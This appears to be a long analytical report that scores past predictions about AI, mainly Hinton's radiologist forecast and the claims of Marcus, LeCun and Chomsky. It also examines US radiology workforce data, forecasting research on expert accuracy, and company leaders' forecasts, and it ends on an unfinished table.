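Hinton gave no figures for employment, so the test is whether the need for radiologists fell. The fullest data are from the United States. A study in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*, covered in Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, used national records of training places and a government file on health workers, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The American College of Radiology, the profession's main body, also publishes research by its own institute. Figures for pay and vacancies are less solid because they come from a survey and a recruitment site, both cited in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

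| Measure | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | Up about 12% from 2010 to 2022, to 38,306 | Radiology Business |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 in 2010, 11.5 in 2022 | Radiology Business |
| Radiologists working in medical practices | Up 17.3% from 2014 to 2023 | American College of Radiology |
| Training places offered each year | Up about 33% from 2010 to 2025, to 1,449 | Radiology Business |
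| Share of radiologists leaving each year | 1.1% in 2014, 2.5% in 2022 | American College of Radiology |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Advertised jobs | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

The two headcounts use different records and cover different years, but both show an increase. Most of the rise in radiologists' pay only kept up with inflation, so it is less dramatic than headlines suggest. Gans quotes an average of $520,000 for 2025 from another source, 48% more than in 2015, while American prices rose by about a third over the same decade.

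The College links the departures to heavy workloads and burnout. The departure rate is the only figure that might seem to favour Hinton, since people could be leaving because they think the profession is doomed. But the College says the rate had nearly doubled by 2019, before the pandemic, when few radiologists had AI tools that might threaten their jobs.

Projections point to a continuing shortage. A US government agency for health resources estimated in December 2025 that the country would have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038. The College's research institute expects imaging to grow by 17% to 27% by 2055, depending on the type of scan. It expects the number of radiologists to rise by 20.9% if they keep leaving at the rate they have since the pandemic, and Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* gives a headline figure of nearly 26%.

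These long projections deserve less trust than the counts. The institute belongs to a profession that wants more training places, and the studies came out days after the College had asked Congress for more. Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* quotes radiologists who doubt anyone can see 30 years ahead. The projections are based mainly on population growth, ageing and radiologists' departures, so they don't show what a much better scan-reading program would do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) have a similar limitation. They assume that technology will advance at about its historical pace, and the bureau warns that its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster.

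Hinton's implied forecast about employment in 2026 was wrong, because the number of radiologists and the demand for them both rose. Marcus's prediction for 2025, that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI, was correct. So was the persistence forecast, which assumes that things continue as they were.

### Why faster reading did not mean fewer radiologists

A radiologist's job contains many tasks, and AI so far helps with one of them. Gans puts diagnosis at about a third of radiologists' time. The rest goes on overseeing examinations, talking to other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and deciding which scans to do and how. Let s be the share of working time spent on reading, a the share of that reading AI takes over, and g the growth in the number of scans. If the other tasks grow in step with the scans, then

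radiologists needed, compared with before = (1 + g) × (1 − s × a)

If s is one third and a is 0.44, the saving in MASAI, the second bracket is about 0.85. Hospitals would then need as many radiologists as before if the number of scans grew by 17%. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would require 7% more radiologists. Even if AI did all the reading, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before if scans grew by 50%. The example probably overstates how much work AI saves, because the saving from one kind of screening is unlikely to apply to everything a radiologist reads.

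Hinton argues that AI caused the growth in scans. He says the radiologist's time is a significant part of what a scan costs, so faster reading makes scans cheaper and doctors order more. His reasoning is sound, and it probably explains some of the growth. But the American College of Radiology attributes rising volumes to an ageing population, better imaging technology and unnecessary scans. Insurers also pay for most scans, so savings from faster reading do not automatically reach the person who orders the scan. It is hard to say how much of the 25% growth would have happened without AI.

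Rules and liability slowed adoption further. Medicare and Medicaid, the American government's health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A company that retrains an approved program needs new approval. Private insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis, Gans notes, because one faulty program could harm far more patients than one bad doctor. It is also unclear who is liable when a program misses a diagnosis.

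Some of these rules may remain after the reasons for them are gone, but the caution also has a technical basis. Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even a program that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes a person would not. A hospital that replaced its radiologists with such a program would face errors it isn't used to, so it has an incentive to keep both.

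A defender of Hinton can say that payment rules don't affect what deep learning can do. A comment in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* similarly proposes testing whether AI could replace radiologists by November 2026, leaving aside legal requirements. That is a fair test of his capability forecast, but anyone forecasting employment has to allow for licensing and insurance, which were as much a part of hospitals in 2016 as they are now.

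Gans thinks other workers should be more confident that AI will not replace them if radiologists, who were widely expected to be replaced first, are thriving. That would offer little reassurance to call-centre workers, though, because their employers don't need a licensed human on the line and customers won't call more often if calls become cheaper.

 Hinton makes the same distinction. He expects AI to replace call-centre staff because demand for their work is not very elastic.

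### The advice, and whether students took it

Training a radiologist after medical school takes five or six years. If American programmes had admitted nobody from 2017 onwards, the classes due to finish between 2022 and 2026 would be missing. At roughly 1,200 places a year, that is about 6,000 radiologists, or 16% of the profession, in a country that already has too few. Training too many would have done less harm, since a surplus radiologist is still a qualified doctor who can retrain. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists therefore needed much stronger evidence than promising results in image recognition.

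Radiology training programmes ignored Hinton's prediction and expanded. Its effect on students is harder to establish because the evidence here is anecdotal or speculative. A second-year resident writing in The New Republic was in college when Hinton spoke and knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez she worries that the hype may discourage medical students.

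A national survey of Canadian medical students, published in 2019 by Bo Gong and colleagues, is better evidence. About one in six of the students who would otherwise have put radiology first said that anxiety about AI would stop them from considering it. The survey measured anxiety about AI in general, at a time when AI was in the news a lot, so it can't isolate the effect of Hinton's remark in Toronto.

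Any effect Hinton's prediction had on the number of American radiology residents was small or did not last. That number rose by about 23%, to 5,630 in 2024, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the specialty as one of the most competitive to enter. The totals might not show a temporary dip in applications, because a popular programme can lose applicants and still fill its places.

The advice itself **cannot be scored**, but the reason for it, that hospitals would not need the people then starting their training, was wrong.

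### Hinton's explanations

Hinton has admitted his mistake more plainly than most of the other academics have. In May 2025 he told Steve Lohr of the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying this would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

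Hinton was franker on the Big Technology podcast in June 2026. He called it "a bad prediction" and attributed the error to elastic demand and to not knowing enough about what radiologists do (*He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, 2026). His "model for radiologist" was a former student with a medical degree who didn't particularly like people and so took a job reading scans all day.

The story of the student is a better explanation than the one from 2025 because it accounts for Hinton's advice as well as his forecast. If he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had known that it was a third of the job, he would have had no reason to tell hospitals to stop training radiologists.

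Hinton's memory of the occasion is less reliable. He told the podcast that he hadn't regarded the remark as a public statement and that it was "just a lecture at a hospital", but a video shows him saying it on stage at the conference. He may be thinking of another talk, since he told the magazine interviewer that he had also said it at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well". He also now remembers predicting that radiologists would not be reading scans after about five years, which is stronger than what he said and leaves out the hedge.

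The defence that Hinton was right about the direction and wrong about the date holds for AI's capability. Programs read scans far better than they did in 2016, and the general models improved a great deal within a single year. The defence fails for radiologists' employment, which rose instead of falling. It also doesn't make his dated forecast correct. Few people in 2016 would have disputed that image recognition would steadily improve, and Hinton's forecast was striking and worth quoting for ten years because it gave a date.

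Hinton has since made new predictions. On the podcast he said, without giving a deadline, that AI would eventually do nearly all the reading, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases, and that he didn't know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today. In another talk, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he had underestimated the time by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years gives a deadline of October 2031, so the claim that AI will largely have replaced radiologists at reading scans by then is a new forecast, and **not yet due**.

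## Adding up the scores and comparing them with other forecasters

The table below lists all the verdicts. Each part of a claim has its own row, with one result for the strict reading and one for the charitable reading. Marcus's numbered lists would fill dozens of rows, so his items on the same subject share a row, with the number of items in brackets. A list item that was scored as partly right counts here as wrong on the strict reading and right on the charitable one.

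Marcus's list for GPT-5 is left out of the tally because it repeats his list for GPT-4. His item combining three forecasts about o3 has no verdict, and the deadline for his 2026 predictions has not passed.

| Claim | Kind | Strict reading | Charitable reading | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller: no pure language model can add three and five | Task | Wrong | Wrong | Underrated AI |
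| LeCun: no machine trained on text will learn that objects move with a pushed table | Task | Wrong | Wrong | Underrated AI |
| Chomsky and co-authors: programs may misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | Task | Wrong | Wrong | Underrated AI |
| Caplan: no A's on five of six exams by 2029 | Task | Almost certainly wrong | Almost certainly wrong | Underrated AI |
| Chomsky and co-authors: programs cannot explain why an apple falls | Task | Wrong | Cannot be scored | Underrated AI |
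| Hofstadter: GPT-3 cannot tell sense from nonsense | Task | Wrong | Right | Underrated AI |
| LeCun: language models can't plan | Task | Wrong | Right | Underrated AI |
| Kambhampati: language models can't plan or check plans unaided | Task | Wrong | Right | Underrated AI |
| Marcus: no versatile household robot in 2025 | Task | Right | Right | None |
| Bender and Koller: no useful advice about the bear; failure in a sensitive Turing test (2) | Task | Unsettled | Unsettled | – |
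| Hinton: AI will read scans better than radiologists by 2026 | Task (AI will succeed) | Wrong | Right | Overrated AI |
| Marcus: the measured ability of deep learning will stop rising | Trend or method | Wrong | Wrong | Underrated AI |
| Marcus: bigger pre-training is close to its limit | Trend or method | Wrong | Right | Underrated AI |
| Marcus: lasting progress needs neurosymbolic AI | Trend or method | Wrong | Right | Underrated AI |
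| Marcus: no massive advance in 2024 | Trend or method | Wrong | Right | Underrated AI |
| LeCun: errors add up until long answers fail | Trend or method | Wrong | Right | Underrated AI |
| Chomsky and co-authors: models learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones | Trend or method | Wrong | Right | Overrated AI |
| Marcus: errors, hallucinations and other faults will persist (10) | Reliability | 10 right | 10 right | None |
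| Marcus: GPT-4 is not AGI, no AGI in 2025, at most four of ten tasks solved in 2025 (3) | AGI | 3 right | 3 right | None |
| Marcus: other items from the 2024 and 2025 lists (14) | Economy and society | 7 right, 6 wrong, 1 cannot be scored | 13 right, 1 cannot be scored | Mixed |
| Marcus: AI companies' valuations start to fall in 2025 | Economy and society | Wrong | Wrong | Underrated AI |
| Marcus: European systems catch up in 2025 | Economy and society | Wrong | Wrong | Overrated Europe |
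| Marcus: a large cyberattack using generative AI in 2025 | Economy and society | Wrong | Right | Overrated AI |
| Hinton: hospitals will need fewer radiologists | Economy and society | Wrong | Wrong | Overrated AI |
| LeCun: text alone is not enough; language models lose their central place by 2030; they never reach human level (3) | AGI and long term | Not yet due | Not yet due | – |
| Marcus: AGI needs more than language models (2); the tasks for 2027 and 2029 (2) | AGI and long term | Not yet due | Not yet due | – |
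| Chomsky and co-authors: no AGI while programs like ChatGPT dominate | AGI and long term | Not yet due | Not yet due | – |
| Hofstadter: a machine that knows itself is decades away | AGI and long term | Not yet due | Not yet due | – |
| Hinton: AI does nearly all reading of scans by October 2031 | Task (AI will succeed) | Not yet due | Not yet due | – |
| Bender and Koller on meaning; Chomsky and co-authors on true intelligence; LeCun on cats and on "primitive" abilities (4) | Theory | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | – |
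| Hinton: stop training radiologists | Advice | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | – |

### Which kinds of claim held up

Events have settled 46 of these claims, at least on the strict reading.

| Kind of claim | Settled | Right on the strict reading | Right on the charitable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do a named task | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| AI will do a named task | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trend or method | 6 | 0 | 5 |
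| Reliability | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AGI by a certain date | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Economy and society | 17 | 7 | 14 |

Claims that AI cannot do a specific task did worse than claims about reliability or AGI on both readings. Of the six claims about trends and methods, none was right on one reading and five were right on the other. Claims about the economy and society fell in between, and their clearest misses were in opposite directions. Hinton expected AI to reduce the need for a profession, while Marcus expected investors to lose confidence in AI companies.

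The comparison between tasks and reliability is flawed because Marcus predicted that faults would last another year or until the next model, while several of the task claims had no time limit and so had longer to fail. The extra time made little difference, though. Evidence against seven of the eight failed task claims already existed when they were made or appeared within eight months. Only LeCun's prediction about the table would clearly have survived a one-year deadline, since it lasted fourteen months as far as the public evidence shows.

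The one task claim that held up on the strict reading was about household robots. All eight claims that failed were about tasks a program does by producing text, so the pattern may not apply to claims about physical work.

Claims about reliability are also much easier to get right, because the prediction that hallucinations will continue fails only if they practically disappear. Even a chatbot that made a false statement in just one answer out of 10,000 would have only about a 0.005% chance (0.9999^100,000) of giving 100,000 answers without one. Marcus's perfect score on reliability therefore reflects his choice of safe predictions as well as his understanding of the faults.

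Of the 15 strict misses about tasks, trends and methods, 13 underrated AI. One exception is Hinton's prediction. The other is the claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as they learn possible ones, which overrated the models.

### Why there is no overall percentage

The success rate depends heavily on how strictly the claims are read and whether Marcus is included. On the strict reading, 21 of the 46 settled claims were right, or 46%. On the charitable reading, which leaves out Chomsky's apple example, 37 of 45 were right, or 82%. Marcus made 34 of the 46 claims. Without his, none of the remaining 12 were right on the strict reading, and six of 11 were right on the charitable one.

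These claims are not a random sample either. Journalists and bloggers repeat LeCun's remark about the table because GPT-4 answered the question correctly. Suppose scientists make 100 public predictions, 20 of them fail, and people keep quoting every failure but only one in ten successes. Then 20 failures and 8 successes stay in circulation, and 71% of the famous predictions are wrong, although the scientists were right 80% of the time. Hinton's prediction is also famous because it failed, so the effect is not limited to sceptics.

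Collecting predictions differently can reverse the result. Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and ten false. Nine of the ten overestimated AI, and the tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated reasoning models. Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and points out that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. The *State of AI Report* selects by outcome on one page, which lists 11 successful forecasts and no misses but links to the full record.

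The claims also overlap. Marcus's ten reliability predictions cover only a few faults, and hallucinations appear in all three of his lists. LeCun and Kambhampati both said that language models can't plan, and the same test results count against both claims. Counting overlapping claims separately makes the evidence look larger than it is. Also, the claims without a deadline could be proved wrong but never confirmed.

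### What a fair sample would need

A fair test would start with one person and a fixed period, chosen before anyone looks at the results. For Marcus, that could mean every newsletter post, article, interview and testimony from 2022 to 2025. Two people would independently extract every claim with a stated or clearly implied deadline and count repeated claims once. Undated claims would go into a separate list. Others would remove the names, write the resolution rules without knowing the outcomes, and pass the claims to judges.

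The judges should also grade an optimist's claims from the same years, mixed in with the sceptic's so that they can't guess which side made each claim. Without that second set, a success rate of 60% would be hard to interpret, because the questions might have been easy.

The sample has to be large, because even 46 independent claims drawn at random would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The dataset of Marcus's claims that Claude and ChatGPT graded is large enough, but people would have to grade the claims again. For the other academics, there may not be enough dated claims to sample.

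### Company leaders

In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted in a live discussion on X that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as quoted in Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk called this a guess and based it on the amount of AI hardware, which he thought was growing at least tenfold every year, and on software breakthroughs. Marcus offered to bet against him, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the stakes to $10 million.

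Taylor judged the forecast "mostly false" and said AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. By the end of 2025, models could beat nearly everyone at competition mathematics but were still unreliable on long software tasks. Musk compared AI with a whole person, so excelling in some subjects is not enough. His forecast was **wrong**, with a Brier score of 0.49 if "probably" means 70%.

In 2025, according to Taylor's collection, Musk said that digital superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". His new deadline was therefore the end of 2026. He declared superintelligence achieved after the Riemann proof, but the proof is evidence only about mathematics, and his definition covers every field.

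According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript of March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei thought that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. In a photo caption, Fortune (2025) omitted the "may" and reported that he had said AI would be writing all code within a year.

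Six months later, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. These estimates are rough because they came from a chatbot's reading of industry surveys, but both are far below 90%.

A charitable reading limits the forecast to Anthropic. Seven months after the forecast, the AI safety group Redwood Research adopted that reading in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and concluded that the 90% figure still wasn't true. Progress was fast, though. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by January 2026 the head of Claude Code had not written any code himself for more than two months.

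Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He called the share of lines "a very weak criterion" and said that people had misunderstood him as predicting that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives a less favourable figure, reporting that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast.

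The first part was wrong on both readings. After six months the industry had not reached 90% and, according to outside evidence, neither had Anthropic. The second part was wrong for the industry and for Anthropic as a whole, though true of some individual engineers. But Amodei was much closer than the persistence forecast, which assumes no change. Anthropic put Claude's share in the low single digits before February 2025, so that forecast would have been off by more than 75 percentage points at Anthropic.

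He is also right that the share of lines means little, which makes the forecast less dramatic than it sounded. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and AI does 90% of it instantly, the engineer works about 1.8 times as fast, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 1.8. Redwood Research also guessed that the gain would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15% to 20% in total.

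One of Amodei's older forecasts did better. Patel recalled that in 2023 Amodei had predicted that within three years an hour's conversation with an AI system would be hard to distinguish from one with a well-educated person. Patel judged this correct, but said that he himself had expected such a system to automate much of white-collar work, which had not happened.

### Expert panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So specialists answering precise questions erred in the same direction as most of the academics here. The institute graded its own panel, but its finding that the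 experts were too cautious does not make the panel look good.

Most of the panel's larger forecasts are not yet due. Taylor reports that the panel expects AI's share of US electricity use to rise from 1% to 7% by 2030, and the share of working hours that involve AI to rise from 2% to 18%. Unlike most of the academics' claims, both forecasts include a number and a date.

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the events of 2025. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the persistence forecast, which starts from the best scores after OpenAI announced o3 in December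 2024.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error of the median | Error of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
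| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points |

The median forecast beat persistence on all five benchmarks. It was too high only on SWE-bench Verified, possibly because some of the benchmark's questions were faulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed found that at least 59.4% had test cases that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, enough to keep a good model below 88%. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty questions held scores down.

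The forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure was about 0.6%, close to where it had started.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, with medians of 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose, so the medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Predicting no change with full confidence would have scored 1.

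People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later, which is a reason not to judge someone's view of AGI by their one-year forecasts, or vice versa. The survey's organisers helped to write the review, and one of them, the AI Futures Project, is known for predicting rapid progress, though benchmark scores leave little room for generous grading.

A good record one year does not guarantee a good one the next. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third among the 421. In January 2026 she predicted that by December the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* she called her forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed more than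 100 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's tasks can't measure much longer horizons, so her original forecast may never get a precise score, even though it had a number and a date.

### Published scorecards

In 2018, Rodney Brooks made predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he reviews them every January. Most take the form "no earlier than" or "by" a certain year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018.

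His best-known success in AI depends on a generous reading. He predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from research already published. He counts language models, which gained that status in 2023 and depend on a paper from 2017. The timing was right, but language models are a form of deep learning, so on a strict reading the prediction has not come true yet. He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models, and that he was too optimistic in expecting conversational agents with long-term memory on the market by 2025.

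In mid-2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions ahead of their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. By his account, all six "no earlier than" predictions were right. The seventh, that tourists would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, was wrong. Marcus's lists show the same pattern. But Brooks's predictions of no change were harder to make, because he published them in 2018, when many companies were promising driverless taxis within a few years.

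Brooks grades his own predictions, which gives him some discretion. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where a technology seems to have arrived before he expected but people secretly help it, such as the remote staff who assist Waymo's driverless taxis. The distinction is fair, but he decides when it applies. In 2026 he dropped it for one forecast and accepted taxis with remote operators as driverless, which made that forecast easier to prove wrong. He had also left out a prediction about the price of Bitcoin because he had no expertise in it, a caution Hinton did not show when he made predictions about hospitals.

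The State of AI Report gets about half of its forecasts right. The report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its forecasts are about unusual events, and a rough check supports this. If the 13 partly correct forecasts are left out, a forecaster who always predicted no change would have been right on 27 of the remaining 56, compared with the report's 33. Those 27 are the report's 23 misses and four hits that were predictions of no change. The report did better on what companies would build and sell than on investment or geopolitics, and it attributes its misses mainly to timing.

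The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and some grades are open to dispute. It counted a forecast of more than $100 million in funding for "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" as a hit because Anthropic raised far more, though Anthropic also builds and sells commercial models. The report says every prediction is written so anyone can check it, but its *AI predictions for 2027* includes one that reads only "AGI 2027", with no definition.

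The AI Futures Project graded a different kind of forecast, its scenario AI 2027, which was published in April 2025 and described AI automating programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Early in 2026 the project compared 2025 with the scenario and found that progress on the quantities it had predicted was running at about 65% of the expected pace. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gave 75%, but seven of them were about computing power. The project judged most of its descriptions of events to be on schedule, but conceded that one had been easy because it was already true at publication. At 65% of the pace, the jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

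These records differ in who graded them and in how closely their questions resemble the academics' claims.

| Forecaster | Who graded the forecasts | Are the questions comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Taylor | Yes, with Marcus's prediction of no AGI in 2025 |
| Amodei | Taylor, Redwood Research and Amodei himself | Partly, because he predicted a share of work and not whether AI can do a task |
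| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The institute | Partly, on AGI dates, which are not yet due |
| The 421 survey forecasters | Epoch AI and the survey's organisers | Hardly, because they forecast numbers one year ahead |
| Brooks | Brooks | Partly, because he predicted what would not happen before a date, but mostly about cars, robots and rockets |
| State of AI Report | Its authors | Hardly, because most of its forecasts are about change within a year |
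| AI Futures Project | Its authors | Hardly, because they measured the pace of a whole scenario |

The only direct comparison between an academic and another forecaster is on whether AI would overtake people by the end of 2025, where Marcus was more accurate than Musk. None of the academics forecast a benchmark score for 2025, so the 421 forecasters can be compared only with the persistence forecast, which they beat on every benchmark.

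## How much weight the record should carry

People who discount an academic's new prediction because an earlier one was wrong assume that accuracy on past questions carries over to future ones, that the new question resembles the old one, and that the academic still reasons the same way. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true.

### Whether past accuracy predicts future accuracy

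People's past accuracy predicts their later accuracy, given enough questions. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, followed volunteers in a tournament on geopolitical questions run for a US intelligence research agency. They used each person's results on the questions that settled first to predict that person's accuracy on the rest. Once 20 questions had settled, past results predicted later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge did. After 80, the best model, which combined past results with those tests, explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between people. After only ten, past results did not improve the predictions enough to justify a more complicated model.

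Apart from Marcus, none of the academics has more than three settled claims. Marcus has 34, but many of them only say that things would stay as they were. To see how little three results can show, suppose that critics' true success rates on one kind of claim average 50%, and that about two thirds of critics lie between 35% and 65%. A standard way of combining that assumption with a person's record gives roughly

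expected success rate = (5 + claims right) ÷ (10 + claims settled)

Someone who got none of three predictions right would then have an expected rate of 38%, compared with 17% for someone who got none of 20 right. Three failures lower the expected rate by about 12 percentage points. Even that is probably too much, since people tend to quote the claims that failed.

A miss is also weaker evidence about a person's judgment if good forecasters made the same one. In 2022, the year LeCun made his prediction about the table and Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in a tournament on long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI then made on three language benchmarks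 and at the Mathematical Olympiad. The domain experts gave it 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold medal alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

If a good forecaster had an 80% chance of underrating AI in 2022 and a poor one had a 95% chance, one such mistake multiplies the odds that the speaker is a poor forecaster by only about 1.2 (0.95 ÷ 0.80). The academics who said "never" still did worse than the superforecasters, because "never" gave listeners no reason to allow for the event, as a 10% chance would have.

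### Experts with one big theory

Much of the suspicion of confident experts goes back to Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) explains that he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts, about 290 per person. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called people who interpret the world through one favourite theory "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas and tolerate uncertainty "foxes". The foxes were usually more accurate.

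Foxes predicted better than hedgehogs, but neither group did well. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%. Statistical models that extrapolated from past data explained 47% on average. Education and years of experience made no significant difference. Better-known experts did slightly worse, but fame may not be the cause. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* notes that the media seek out decisive, flamboyant hedgehogs, so famous experts may do worse mainly because more of them are hedgehogs.

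Tetlock's finding about hedgehogs doesn't apply directly to the AI critics, because the hedgehogs lost mostly by predicting too much change, while the critics who got tasks and trends wrong nearly all predicted too little. Expecting the status quo helped the foxes in Tetlock's data, but the same habit may have hurt the superforecasters when they estimated AI progress in 2022. Hinton's forecast about radiologists fits the hedgehog pattern better than most of the sceptics' claims do.

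No one has given these academics the questionnaire Philip Tetlock used to identify "hedgehogs", forecasters who rely on one big theory. Chomsky's universal grammar and Marcus's emphasis on symbols look like theories of this kind, but so does the belief that neural networks will do nearly everything. It is circular to call someone a hedgehog because a prediction failed and then use the label to explain the failure.

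Tetlock's study has other limits. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the questions were hard and the experts had little at stake, so many answers were probably given without much thought. He also stresses that undergraduates did far worse than the experts, a result people seldom repeat. A poor expert record is therefore no reason to prefer an amateur's guess. Feedback in politics is also slow and unclear. Experts predict better when feedback is regular and clear, as Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) observe of weather forecasters and bookmakers in *How generalizable is good judgment*. AI researchers get new test results every few months, so they should have found it easier to correct themselves than Tetlock's experts did.

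### Whether the new question resembles the old one

General forecasting skill seems to exist. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's better forecasters were also better at long range and outside their own fields. *Expert Political Judgment* describes an odd exception: hedgehogs, the experts who rely on one big idea, did worse in their own specialty than outside it. More recently, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* described a one-hour test that explained 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on many kinds of events.

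Predicting AI may also require specialist knowledge, so a good record on other subjects, such as elections, may not be enough. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* argues that anyone predicting what larger models will do has to understand some machine learning, and casts doubt on the idea that generalists beat experts in a field with clear evidence. The 2022 tournament supports this a little. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 settled questions, but the experts gave AI's actual progress two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did.

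In the same tournament, accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate significantly with beliefs about long-term catastrophe. In September 2026, according to Prospect, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate of more than 10% for human extinction from AI within a decade was "not unreasonable". LeCun says he has no such concerns. Hinton's mistake about radiologists and LeCun's about the table are therefore almost no help in judging which of them is right about this risk.

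| New statement | Nearest settled claims | What to infer |
|---|---|---|
| AI will never do some task that consists of writing text or code | All eight failed on a strict reading | Doubt it, whoever says it |
| Models will still make some kind of error next year | All ten held | Believe it, and ask how often |
| Robots will not do some physical job by a given date | One, which held | Too little to go on; the state of current robots is a better guide |
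| AI will shrink a profession, or AI companies will lose value | Clear misses in both directions | Look for economic evidence; technical standing adds little |
| Language models will never reach human level, or AI may destroy humanity | None | Judge the argument itself |

### Whether access to newer models would have helped

One defense of the academics is that they judged the models they could use while companies tested better ones in private. The failed claims about tasks allow a rough check of this defense.

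| Failed claim | First public evidence against it | Could the public have tested it within months? |
|---|---|---|
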